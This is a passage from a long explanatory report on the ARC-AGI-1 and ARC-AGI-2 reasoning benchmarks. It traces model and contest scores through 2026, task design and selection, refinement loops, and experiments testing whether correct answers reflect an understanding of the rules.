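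Cheaper tokens and the end of massive sampling explain part of the fall in cost. Better reasoning training probably explains much of the rest, and greater exposure to ARC-like puzzles may also have helped. The published scores do not show how much each factor contributed.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 37 models with ARC-AGI-1 scores from June to November 2026. Thirty of them scored at least 87.5%, the score o3 had reached using 1,024 samples per task. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with about 27 billion parameters, scored exactly 87.5%.

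Ten of the 37 models scored 98.5%, and none scored higher. The ten come from three companies, so their identical scores are unlikely to be a coincidence. They may all fail the same one or two tasks, which could be unusually hard or flawed. The test no longer separates these models, even though their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

The public tasks are nearly all solved too. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model failed only 5 of the 400 public evaluation tasks at its maximum reasoning setting and 4 at the setting below. The model scored 97.5% on the semi-private tasks at both settings. More computing halved o3's errors, but it made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 5, because the model had almost no errors left to remove.

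The test still distinguishes weaker models. The lowest score on the 2026 list is 22.7%, for a model from Nvidia, and several small models score between 50% and 85%.

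## ARC-AGI-2 and its first scores

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 test. The designers had started work on it in late 2021, before reasoning models existed. They wanted to make the test harder and fix faults they had found in the first one.

### What the designers wanted to fix

Their main complaint was that brute force could solve too much of ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry of 2020 solved about a fifth of the private tasks. According to Chollet and colleagues, a later analysis of all the entries found that 49% of those tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly with some form of exhaustive program search. A good score could therefore come from computing power as much as from working out unfamiliar rules. Vahdati and colleagues explain that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps of reasoning, so the right program is short enough for a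 search to find.

| Fault in ARC-AGI-1 | Change in ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search could solve about half of the private tasks | The designers removed every task that a 2020 entry had solved from the evaluation sets and wrote new tasks with more steps |
| The public tasks were easier than the hidden ones | They matched the three evaluation sets using results from human testers |
| Teams had received thousands of scores on the same 100 private tasks | During the contest, teams see only their semi-private scores; ARC Prize reports private scores once, after the contest closes |
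| There was no consistent human data for the hidden tasks | They tested more than 400 people in person |
| Very capable people could solve over 97% of the tasks with little effort | They chose harder tasks to leave more room at the top |

The new tasks are also less alike. Reviewers compared all the candidate tasks, looking for pairs that a single program could probably solve, and removed the overlap.

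### What the new tasks demand

Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks apply one rule to the whole grid, such as making every object fall to the bottom. ARC Prize found that reasoning models could reliably discover and apply such rules. ARC-AGI-2's designers concentrated on three things the models did badly.

One is interpreting symbols whose meaning the task itself defines. In one public task, coloured rectangles with holes in them form a key, which tells the solver what colour to give any shape with the same number of holes. The following toy task, which is not from the test, works the same way:

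```
input                    output
3 3 3 0 2 2 2 2 2        3 3 3 0 2 2 2 2 2
3 0 3 0 2 0 2 0 2        3 0 3 0 2 0 2 0 2
3 3 3 0 2 2 2 2 2        3 3 3 0 2 2 2 2 2
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5 5        2 2 2 0 0 3 3 3 3
5 0 5 0 0 5 0 0 5        2 0 2 0 0 3 0 0 3
5 5 5 0 0 5 5 5 5        2 2 2 0 0 3 3 3 3
5 0 5 0 0 0 0 0 0        2 0 2 0 0 0 0 0 0
5 5 5 0 0 0 0 0 0        2 2 2 0 0 0 0 0 0
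```

The two shapes at the top are a key, in which colour 3 stands for one hole and colour 2 for two. Below them, the left-hand shape has two holes, so it becomes colour 2. The right-hand shape has a single hole, two cells wide, so it becomes colour 3. A solver that matched the shapes by width would get both wrong, and one that counted empty cells would get the right-hand shape wrong. Each step is easy, but the solver first has to realise that the top shapes are a key and that the number of holes determines the colour. ARC Prize reported that reasoning models tried symmetry and mirroring in such tasks, and even identified which elements were connected, but did not treat the symbols as standing for anything. It gave examples but did not say how often this happened.

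Other tasks combine rules, either all at once or in sequence. In one task, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on the one before. A single wrong cell fails the task, so a solver that places each of six objects correctly 90% of the time completes the task 53% of the time (0.9^6). At 70% per object, it completes the task 12% of the time.

In the third kind of task, the context determines how a rule applies. One task requires the solver to isolate shapes and stack them at the left or right of the grid, depending on the colour of each shape's outline. A solver that always stacks on the left fails, even though it has understood most of the rule. ARC Prize found that models tended to fix on surface patterns and miss the principle for choosing between them.

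### How the designers filled the sets

The candidates were new tasks, written by the foundation's staff and partners, and unused tasks left over from earlier versions. After the human tests, the designers used the share of people who had fully solved each task to match the three evaluation sets of 120 tasks for difficulty. They did not match the public training set of 1,000, where they put the tasks that most people solved easily. (*ARC Prize 2025* instead gives 400 training tasks, all from ARC-AGI-1.)

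Because of this matching, Chollet and colleagues expected a system's average scores on the three sets to differ by less than one point, unless the system had been tuned to some of the tasks. A single result will vary more than that, because a system that solves half of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points. A gap of several points between two sets can therefore easily be due to chance.

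The designers put new tasks mainly in the hidden sets and left tasks that were already public in the public set. A model may have seen some of those older tasks in training, so its public score could be too high even though people find the sets equally hard.

### The scores of March to May 2025

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (base model) | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |
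| DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero (reasoning models) | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| o1-pro (reasoning model) | about 50% | about 1% (partial results) | about $200 |
| The ARChitects' 2024 contest program | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| Released o4-mini, medium setting | 42% | 2.3% | $0.23 |
| Released o3, medium setting | 53% | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| Average person, two tries | 60.2%; ARC Prize listed the three-try figure, 64.2% | 60% | $17 |

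ARC Prize did not run the o3 preview on the new test. It estimated the 4% from the model's results on ARC-AGI-1 tasks that had carried over, and the $200 is the cost of the December run at o1-pro's price. It also thought the preview's high setting might reach 15% to 20%, at thousands of dollars per task. The released o3 scored 2.9% in ARC Prize's April post and 3.0% on its leaderboard, as the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* noted.

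ARC Prize summarized the base models' results as 0%. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 did score 0%, but *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025) also listed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.3%, at a cost of less than half a cent per task.

Differences this small mean little, because one task in 120 is worth 0.83 points and the whole range from GPT-4.5 to the o3 preview is about five tasks. Some scores, such as o3's 1.9% at its low setting, do not match any whole number of tasks, probably because a system gets part credit on a task with more than one test grid. Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful. By May they listed o3-mini at 3.0%, although ARC Prize had given it 0.0% at launch, and the paper does not explain the change. Wind's 2020 program, which uses no machine learning, scored 1.6%, the same as o4-mini at its low setting.

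Results at the high setting did not help distinguish the released models. At that setting, o4-mini returned answers to only 11 of the 120 tasks and got two right. ARC Prize considered the result unrepresentative and left it off its leaderboard.

ARC-AGI-2 had more room at the top of the scale, as its designers had wanted, but for the first few months it did not separate low-scoring systems. In April, ARC Prize said ARC-AGI-1 was more sensitive for the models of the time, and it kept using both tests.

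### Why cost became part of the result

ARC Prize began requiring costs in its results when it tested o3, and with ARC-AGI-2 it extended the rule to all its reporting. It did this partly because the o3 preview's score had depended on how much computing the model used, and partly because Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency. Exhaustive search would eventually solve any grid puzzle, so a score obtained with unlimited resources shows very little. ARC Prize chose dollars because both human and machine work can be priced, but it called cost a starting point and expected the industry to find a better measure.

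The estimates for the o3 preview show why ARC Prize also claimed that more test-time compute alone would not beat the new test. The high setting used 172 times as much compute as the low one, or about 7.4 doublings. If that raised the score from 4% to 20%, the top of ARC Prize's range, each doubling added a little over two points. Reaching 85% at that rate would take about 38 doublings from the low setting and cost trillions of dollars per task at any of ARC Prize's three prices for o3. This calculation assumes the same model throughout, and a better model could start from a higher score and gain more from each doubling.

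Each contest entry gets about $50 of computing, and a team wins the grand prize only if it reaches 85% within that budget. Johnivan gave the limit as $0.42 per task, which is $50 divided by 120. But an entry has to attempt 240 tasks in one run, so the limit is about $0.21 per task.

Cost per task is a poor measure of the efficiency in Chollet's formula because it leaves out most of a system's prior knowledge and practice. A model trained at great expense on similar puzzles would look efficient if it then solved each one cheaply. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as when ARC Prize's cost estimate for the o3 preview rose tenfold in March 2025 and later fell.

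### Did the designers pick tasks because the models failed them?

The same released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. That drop is less impressive if the designers filled ARC-AGI-2 with puzzles they already knew the models couldn't solve. Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast that interviewed Chollet and Knoop at the launch, wrote in its notes to *ARC Prize v2 Launch! (Francois Chollet and Mike Knoop)* (2025) that the tasks were "adversarially selected" so that leading reasoning models could not solve them.

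The designers' own account is milder. Chollet and colleagues' published selection procedure kept a task if at least two people solved it and it did not duplicate another. The only tasks they removed because a machine had solved them were those from the 2020 contest, and they don't mention discarding a task because a reasoning model solved it. But ARC Prize said it had studied reasoning models' weaknesses and written new tasks to challenge them. When it published o3's failures in December 2024, it asked readers how they would make new tasks harder for o3. The designers also used "existing AI testing" to match the sets, without explaining what that involved.

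Whether the designers targeted kinds of problem or individual tasks affects how to interpret the scores. Suppose two models can each solve 30 of 100 candidate tasks, with no overlap. If the designers delete every task the first model solves, it scores 0%, while the second solves 30 of the remaining 70, or about 43%, though the two are equally able. A low score is better evidence when the model played no part in the selection. The released o3 and o4-mini were not involved in the selection, since ARC Prize was still waiting for access to o3 when it launched the test, and both scored about 3%. But they probably share many weaknesses with the models the designers had studied, so they are not fully independent.

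The estimate for the o3 preview points the other way. The preview scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. If brute force could solve 49 of them, as it could with the private tasks, the preview solved at least about 27 of the other 51, or just over half. Yet ARC Prize based its 4% estimate on tasks carried over from ARC-AGI-1. If the preview did score 4% on those tasks, it had failed nearly all of them, and removing the tasks open to brute force can't account for that. Moving the tasks that people found easy into the training set would explain some of it. ARC Prize may also have adjusted the figure for the new tasks, and it didn't say how many old ones it used. Still, the evaluation sets probably ended up with a larger share of tasks that reasoning models fail than the human filter alone would have produced.

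This was legitimate, since ARC Prize openly looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and says AGI will have arrived when it can no longer find any. But it means the 3% score doesn't estimate how often o3 could solve unfamiliar puzzles in general. Removing the tasks that people failed also widened the gap between people and AI.

Selection can't explain away the gap, though. After a short tutorial and with no specialised knowledge, the average person solved about 60% of the semi-private tasks, or closer to 53% by the estimate in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The models failed almost every task, even though they had already handled the same format well on ARC-AGI-1.

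## How ARC-AGI-2 scores rose

At the start of May 2025, the best released model, o3, solved about 3% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Nine months later, a Google system solved 84.6%. The table shows the main steps, and ARC Prize verified every score on the same 120 semi-private tasks. Some systems are commercial models that answered the puzzles directly. The others combine such a model with outside software that makes it revise its answers.

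| Date | System | Type | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, medium setting | Model | 3.0% | $2.52 |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | Model | 15.9% | $2.17 |
| September 2025 | Eric Pang's system, using Grok 4 | Outside software | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| September 2025 | Jeremy Berman's system, using Grok 4 | Outside software | 29.4% | $30.40 |
| November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Model | 31% | $0.81 |
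| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | Model, long reasoning | 45% | $77.16 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Model | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | Outside software | 54% | $30.57 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | Model, long reasoning | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| 3 February 2026 | Johan Land's system, using mainly GPT-5.2 | Outside software | 72.9% | about $39 |
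| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Model, long reasoning | 84.6% | $13.62 |

Grok 4 solved five times as many tasks as o3 at a slightly lower cost per task, so the first large gain did not come from spending more per task. Small score differences between neighbouring rows of the table mean little. Berman's system solved about four more tasks than Pang's at nearly eight times the cost, and Poetiq's system and GPT-5.2 Pro scored the same.

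The $77.16 for the Deep Think preview is provisional, because ARC Prize calculated it from the price of Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize also treats preview results as unofficial, which may be why its review of the year (ARC Prize, 2025) named Claude Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model at 37.6%, although the preview had already scored 45%.

Scores passed 90% in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% on 9 July. OpenAI's self-reported score for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, is 95.0%. That is in line with ARC Prize's results for the leading models, which run as high as 95.8%.

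When AI overtook the average person depends on which estimate of the human average is used. If people average about 53%, Poetiq's system and GPT-5.2 Pro matched them in December 2025. If people average 60%, the first verified scores above that came in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 also reached 68.8%, according to Vahdati and colleagues. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq had claimed to pass 60% in November 2025. The company appears to have used the public tasks for that claim, and its system scored 54% when ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private tasks.

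### A refinement loop on one task

ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop, a method that drafts a solution to one task, checks it against the examples, and uses the errors to write a better draft. Berman's 2024 system for ARC-AGI-1 already worked this way, and so did the outside software in the table.

Suppose a model has to find the rule for the toy task from the previous section by writing programs. The shapes at the top of the grid form a key, and the correct rule gives each shape of colour 5 the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes.

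1. The model studies the examples and drafts a program. Its first idea is to match shapes by width, so each shape of colour 5 takes the colour of the key shape that is equally wide.
2. The software runs the program on the first example and compares the result with the known output. The left-hand shape, which has 13 cells, turns colour 3 and should be colour 2. The right-hand shape is four cells wide, which matches nothing in the key, so its 10 cells stay as they were. The program gets 58 of the 81 cells right.
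3. The software returns the program to the model with a list of the wrong cells and asks for a better version. The new draft counts the empty cells inside each shape. The left-hand shape is now correct, but the right-hand one has a single hole two cells wide, so the program counts two and picks the wrong colour. It gets 71 cells right.
4. The only remaining error is in the shape with the wide hole. The model changes the program to count separate holes, and all 81 cells are right.
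5. The software tries the program on the second example. Suppose the key is at the bottom of that grid. The program looks for it at the top and fails, so the model rewrites it to treat every shape that isn't colour 5 as part of the key.
6. The program now reproduces all the examples. The software runs it on the test grid and submits the result. If another program also fits every example but gives a different answer, the software can use that as its second try.

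The count of correct cells is a rough guide. The first draft got 58 cells right, the same number a program would get by copying the input unchanged. The list of errors contains more information than the count, and the positions of the errors pointed to the wide hole.

The loop can still settle on a wrong rule that happens to fit every example.

Berman and Pang built different versions, which *ARC Prize 2025* compares. Pang's system writes its programs in Python and builds up a library of useful pieces. Reusing them may be one reason it was cheaper. Berman's 2024 system also wrote code, but in 2025 he had the model write its rules in plain English. Many ARC-AGI-2 rules are easier to describe than to program. A computer can't run English, though, so a model has to apply the rules to every example grid, and a failed check may mean either that the rule was wrong or that the model misapplied it.

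### From outside software into the products

Poetiq's system shows most clearly how much an outside loop added. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose roughly 38-fold, from $0.81 to about $31. According to Poetiq, the same loop brought Claude Opus 4.5 to a similar score for about $60 per task. The benefit therefore did not depend on one company's model, though ARC Prize had verified only the Gemini version.

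ARC Prize reported Poetiq's result on 5 December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Within days GPT-5.2 Pro matched it at about half the cost, with no outside software. In February Land's system, which combined many approaches on top of GPT-5.2, scored 72.9%, nearly 19 points above GPT-5.2 Pro. Nine days later Gemini 3 Deep Think beat his system by almost 12 points at about a third of the cost.

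ARC Prize's explanation is that reasoning models had begun to do something similar on their own. Before answering, these models write text in which they propose a rule, check it against an example, find a conflict and try again. In one passage from ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its current idea "might not fully satisfy the puzzle's constraints" and re-examined the arrangement of boxes. In another, it checked a single cell by its row and column.

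The model does such checks in words, so it can make a mistake in working out what its rule would produce, as Chollet had noted of o3. But it can also use the method on problems where nobody can write an automatic check.

Settings that allow longer reasoning leave more room for these cycles, but not every task needs the extra room. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 task with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same task. A fixed high setting wastes money on easy tasks in this way, which is part of the reason cost per task differs so much between systems with similar scores.

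The loop may have moved only partly into the language model itself. GPT-5.2 Pro and Deep Think are products whose makers don't publish everything that happens between question and answer. They may have one model write a long chain of reasoning, or they may run several chains and choose among the results, which would put part of the loop in the company's own software. ARC Prize had predicted something like this in its review. It expected general-purpose loops to end up "behind the API", on the companies' side of the interface that customers use, while the very best scores on particular tasks would still depend on specialised outside checks.

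Developers kept using outside loops. IntuitionLabs lists scores of 95.1% for Imbue and 97.9% for Confluence Lab in spring 2026, both higher than any model had scored at the time. These scores are not directly comparable to the verified ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* distinguishes between results on semi-private tasks, which the foundation runs itself, and results that developers measure on public tasks and report themselves. Imbue's and Confluence Lab's scores are self-reported. Developers can see the public tasks, so they can adjust a loop until it handles them, even without meaning to.

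Refinement explains only part of the rise. ARC Prize found that refinement works only when the underlying model already knows enough about the kind of task. It also saw signs that the models' training data included a good deal of ARC material, but could not say how much this had helped. For example, Deep Think used ARC's colour names although the prompt did not mention them.

### The 2025 contest

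The sealed contest, which used the same kind of puzzle, ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025 and drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. For each task, an entry could use about three minutes on four graphics processors, or about 20 cents of computing.

NVARC won with 24.03% on the private tasks. The ARChitects, who had won in 2024, came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI came third with 12.64%. The next two teams scored below 7%. No team reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

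NVARC consisted of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. Their system started from a language model with 4 billion parameters (NVIDIA, 2025), small enough to run within the contest limits. They trained it on many generated puzzles beforehand and used test-time training during the contest, as the ARChitects had in 2024. They also combined this model with parts based on a much smaller network that its inventor had trained only on ARC-style puzzles.

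ARC Prize classifies test-time training as a refinement loop. Poetiq's software improves a written solution and NVARC's program improves the network's parameters, both using the examples' known outputs as feedback. A person can read a program or an English rule but cannot easily extract a rule from several billion adjusted parameters.

The ARChitects switched to a model that starts with the whole grid hidden and fills it in by stages. Most language models write the cells one by one from the top left and can't go back to correct an early mistake. The new model also keeps track of each cell's row and column, feeds its own draft back in to improve it, and evaluates candidate answers with the puzzle in several orientations.

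The 2024 version of the ARChitects' program had scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so the best contest result rose eightfold in one season. More computing can explain only a little of the increase. Entries had about 7 minutes of processor time per task in 2024 and 12 in 2025, though on different processors.

NVIDIA wrote that its small model had outperformed far larger and more expensive ones, which was true of several. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 2.3% in spring 2025 at about the same cost per task. But the systems built on Grok 4 had passed 24% in September, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31% by the time NVIDIA published its claim.

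The winners needed hundreds of thousands of generated examples to reach 24%, which Vahdati and colleagues take as confirmation that AI reasoning still depends on knowledge acquired beforehand. NVARC's low cost per task doesn't include the cost of that training. The same objection applies more strongly to the commercial models, whose training nobody outside the companies can inspect.

### The 2026 contest

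ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-2 contest once more, alongside a new one for ARC-AGI-3. In *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, published in March 2026, it announced that this would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2, so the top score would win the grand prize even if it fell short of 85%. It set aside $425,000 for first place, if the team published its code, and another $200,000 for the first entry to reach 85%.

By June the rules had changed, though the total was still $700,000. ARC Prize now offered $275,000 in prizes for the eight highest scores. The guaranteed grand prize, also $275,000, now rewarded explanation as well as performance and would go to the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria. The bonus for the first entry to reach 85% had fallen to $150,000.

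During the season, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) described AlexNot, a program that solves tasks without a neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, breeding new candidates from good ones and using hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge notions to guide the search. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%) with about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task, at a cost of $0.000035.

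The designers had removed the tasks that the 2020 searches could solve, but AlexNot shows that a better-guided search could still solve some of the rest. Case and Danger compare the 13.33% with the top three scores of the 2025 contest, but the 13.33% came from public tasks, which developers can study, and the contest scores came from private ones.

Combining AlexNot with NVARC's published system gave 31.53% on the contest's running leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. That is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score of 24.03%, but part of the difference may come from the change of test set, because NVARC's score was on the private tasks. A gain from combining them is still plausible, since a search over exact programs and a trained network tend to solve different puzzles.

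The final result, which ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026, was much higher. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project founded by Simon Frieder, finished first of 3,543 teams with 91.25%. The winners described the result in a press release, Gerer's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Three other teams also passed 85%, a threshold no contest entry had reached in the two earlier years it was on offer. The winning system ran without internet access and used open-source AI, and its developers have published the code and a paper.

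The press release is the winners' own account, but ARC Prize runs the contest and publishes the results, so a false score would be easy to expose. The 91.25% figure is also a possible score, since it equals 109.5 of 120 tasks and the contest allows partial credit.

### Why the contest fell behind and then caught up

In December 2025 the best contest entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and the best verified commercial system scored 54%. In December 2026 the scores were 91.25% and about 96%. Contest entries and commercial systems were tested on different hidden tasks, so the 2026 gap, about five tasks in 120, may not be a real difference.

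Computing could account for most of the gap in 2025. Three of that year's systems lie close to a single line, on which every doubling of the cost adds about four points:

```
NVARC                        24%  at  $0.20
Gemini 3 Pro                 31%  at  $0.81   2.0 doublings, 3.5 points each
Gemini 3 Pro, Poetiq's loop  54%  at $30.57   5.2 doublings, 4.4 points each
```

The line is weak evidence that NVARC scored about what one would expect for its budget, because the costs measure different things. NVARC's is the price of running rented processors, while the others are what companies charge customers, including any profit. It is also doubtful that NVARC's small model would have gained four points with each doubling of spending up to $30 per task, since more attempts help only if the model sometimes finds the right rule.

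Model size may have mattered for that reason. Vahdati and colleagues put the contest's models at 660 million to 8 billion parameters. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, which are probably hundreds of times larger. A larger model has learned more procedures and can sustain a longer chain of reasoning, so it needs fewer attempts. It also won't fit on the contest's processors, whatever the time limit.

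Practice on similar puzzles alone cannot explain why commercial systems were ahead, because the contest teams practised too, openly and on a huge scale. If anything, they had tailored their models to ARC far more closely than a company would tailor a general product. The commercial models may have benefited from learning a wider variety of material, including other puzzles, programming and mathematics, but outsiders cannot measure this.

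The 2026 result shows that neither a large budget nor a very large model was necessary. ARC Prize describes contest systems as having $50 of computing, a tiny fraction of what one run of the 2025 Deep Think preview cost at its listed price:

```
Deep Think preview, November 2025:  120 tasks × $77.16 = about $9,260 for 45%
Contest entry, November 2026:       about $50 for 91%
```

Scores probably rose mainly because small open models improved. By late 2026 anyone could download, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which equalled o3's best score on ARC-AGI-1. Models of that size were now trained to reason, and had learned to check and revise their work. The contest teams could then add test-time training, generated puzzles and voting to a much stronger model than NVARC had started with.

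In a February 2026 survey, Vahdati and colleagues found that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they took this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in combining several rules. But the ratio had already shrunk for the best commercial systems. The released o3 had scored 18 times higher on ARC-AGI-1 than on ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.2 Pro 1.7 times higher, and Gemini 3 Deep Think 1.1 times higher.

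In February, Vahdati and colleagues asked whether companies were closing the gap in reasoning or "merely masking it with scale", since the leading systems spent $7 to $14 per task while cheap contest entries scored 16% to 24%. The question was reasonable then, but by December four cheap contest entries had passed 85%, so spending at test time can no longer be what hides the weakness. Training beforehand could still be hiding it, so that part of their argument stands.

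The contest score of 91.25% is hard to attribute to leaked answers because it comes from the private tasks, which no company has received. The system could still have practised on so many similar puzzles that few of the hidden rules were really new to it.

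## Does a right answer show that the rule was understood?

By the end of 2026 the best systems solved more than 90% of the hidden tasks in both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. These scores count correct grids, but a system can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. It may have found another rule that gives the same answer on the test grid, or it may have trained on puzzles so similar that it had little left to work out. To tell these cases apart, researchers have run experiments that change one thing about the puzzles, such as their size, their symbols or the accompanying question.

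### Larger grids

Shortly after OpenAI announced o3, Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, examined which public tasks it had failed in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. He sorted the tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above 512 cells, while o3's limit was perhaps 4,096. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have around 1,000 cells, so raising a model's limit past that size takes it from failing most of the test to solving most of it.

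Bober-Irizar checked whether large tasks need more reasoning by using results that LeGris and colleagues had collected from online workers. The workers' success didn't depend on grid size, but o3 did better than the average worker on small tasks and worse on the largest.

He then ran a small experiment on o1-mini. He doubled every row and column, so that each cell became a two-by-two block. An input from the toy task at the beginning of this report would change like this:

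```
1 0        1 1 0 0
0 0        1 1 0 0
           0 0 0 0
           0 0 0 0
```

Enlarging an ARC task leaves its rule essentially the same, and a person would hardly notice the difference. Bober-Irizar started with 57 tasks that o1-mini had solved in ARC Prize's tests. The model solved 39 of them again on the first try, but only 8 of those 39 when they were enlarged. Its answers vary from run to run, which explains some of the loss, but at the earlier rate of 39 in 57 it would still have solved about 27.

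In several of o3's failures, the model seemed to have the right idea but skipped a row or returned a grid of the wrong size. The likely cause is that a language model reads a grid row by row, as one long line, so two cells that touch vertically in a wide grid can be 60 tokens apart. A full-size answer can take 1,800 tokens, and one mistake makes it wrong.

I think this finding counts mainly against the test. ARC-AGI-1 partly measured whether a model could handle long blocks of digits, so its scores probably understated how well older models reasoned and overstated how much better o3 was. Bober-Irizar left open whether the test or the models were at fault, since a general intelligence should be able to handle an awkward format. The experiment also weakens Chollet's 2024 reply to Patel that the obstacle was novelty and not the format, because the model failed the enlarged tasks even though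 they had no new rules.

Grid size matters much less for the strongest models of 2026, which solve nearly all the public evaluation tasks.

### Pictures instead of digits

Showing models ARC puzzles as coloured pictures, the way people see them, may not be enough to match human performance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that models which accept images fall short of people mainly because they perceive the grids badly, not because they are bad at inferring rules. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that both text and pictures have drawbacks. Text flattens the grid into a line, while a picture keeps the layout but reaches the model in square patches whose edges may not line up with the cells.

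*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that the version of GPT-4 that could read images did substantially worse than the text-only version.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), by Beger, Yi and colleagues including Melanie Mitchell, reports a fuller comparison with reasoning models. The comparison used ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles that Mitchell's group published in 2023. The set has 160 tasks covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each task has three test grids, for a total of 480 questions. The models had one try at each question, with a medium reasoning setting. In some runs they could also write and run Python code.

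| Model | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

People, who saw pictures, got 73% right on their first try. o3 did slightly better than people with digits and far worse with pictures. The models often misjudged the size of a grid shown as a picture. Python helped o3 because it could use image-processing software to read the cells.

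The researchers also asked each model to state the rule in words. When given pictures and access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the questions but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The low scores on pictures are therefore evidence of poor image processing, and they underestimate how often the models found the rule. They are not evidence against the test, which normally presents the grids as digits.

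Long answers were a problem with digits too. On tasks that involve removing stray cells and copying out the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people 89%. On counting tasks, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 scored 80% and people 61%.

### Right answers from unintended rules

When the grids were given as digits, the models' stated rules were evidence that they had not always understood the task. Beger and colleagues judged each rule as intended, as unintended but consistent with the examples, or as wrong. One task requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two, which fits every example but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the least frequent values in numerical order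 and take the second smallest, which gave the right answer by luck.

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini and about 19% for Claude. For people it was about 7%, but the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules people gave. Among the rules they could classify, the share was 9%, so o3's was about three times as high.

The stated rules seem to be a fair guide to what the models did, because the answer grid matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases that the researchers checked. But the comparison has some weaknesses:

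- People saw colours and the models saw digits, so only the models could use the numerical order of the colours. Nobody has tested whether people would use it too if they worked from digits.
- Judging rules is partly subjective. Pairs of judges agreed on about 85% of the rules in a sample.
- The models were inconsistent. On 48 questions that each model attempted three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.
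- ConceptARC tasks are simpler than ARC tasks, and shortcuts may be rarer in harder puzzles.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily a mistake. The toy task at the beginning of this report allows the odd rule about the left column, and ARC relies on the solver to prefer the rule that a person would find natural. This finding therefore partly reflects a weakness in the test, because its examples leave room for other rules and its digits suggest some that no person would consider. It also reflects a weakness in the models, which wrote more about cells, rows and values than people did and less about objects, the first item on Chollet's Core Knowledge list. Even so, nearly three quarters of o3's right answers came with the intended rule, so shortcuts cannot explain most of its score.

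### Using a rule in other ways

Someone who has worked out a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this by asking models to use each rule in five other ways. For the toy task, where the single coloured cell determines the colour of the whole output, they would be:

- Write a program that applies the rule. The researchers ran each program on about 300 new examples as well as the original ones.
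- Judge five pairs of grids. A pair that turns one 7 into four 7s follows the rule, and a pair that turns it into three 7s and a 0 does not. All five judgements have to be right.
- Make up a new example.
- Repair an example that contains an error.
- Work backwards from an output to a possible input. Four 8s could come from any grid with a single 8 in it.

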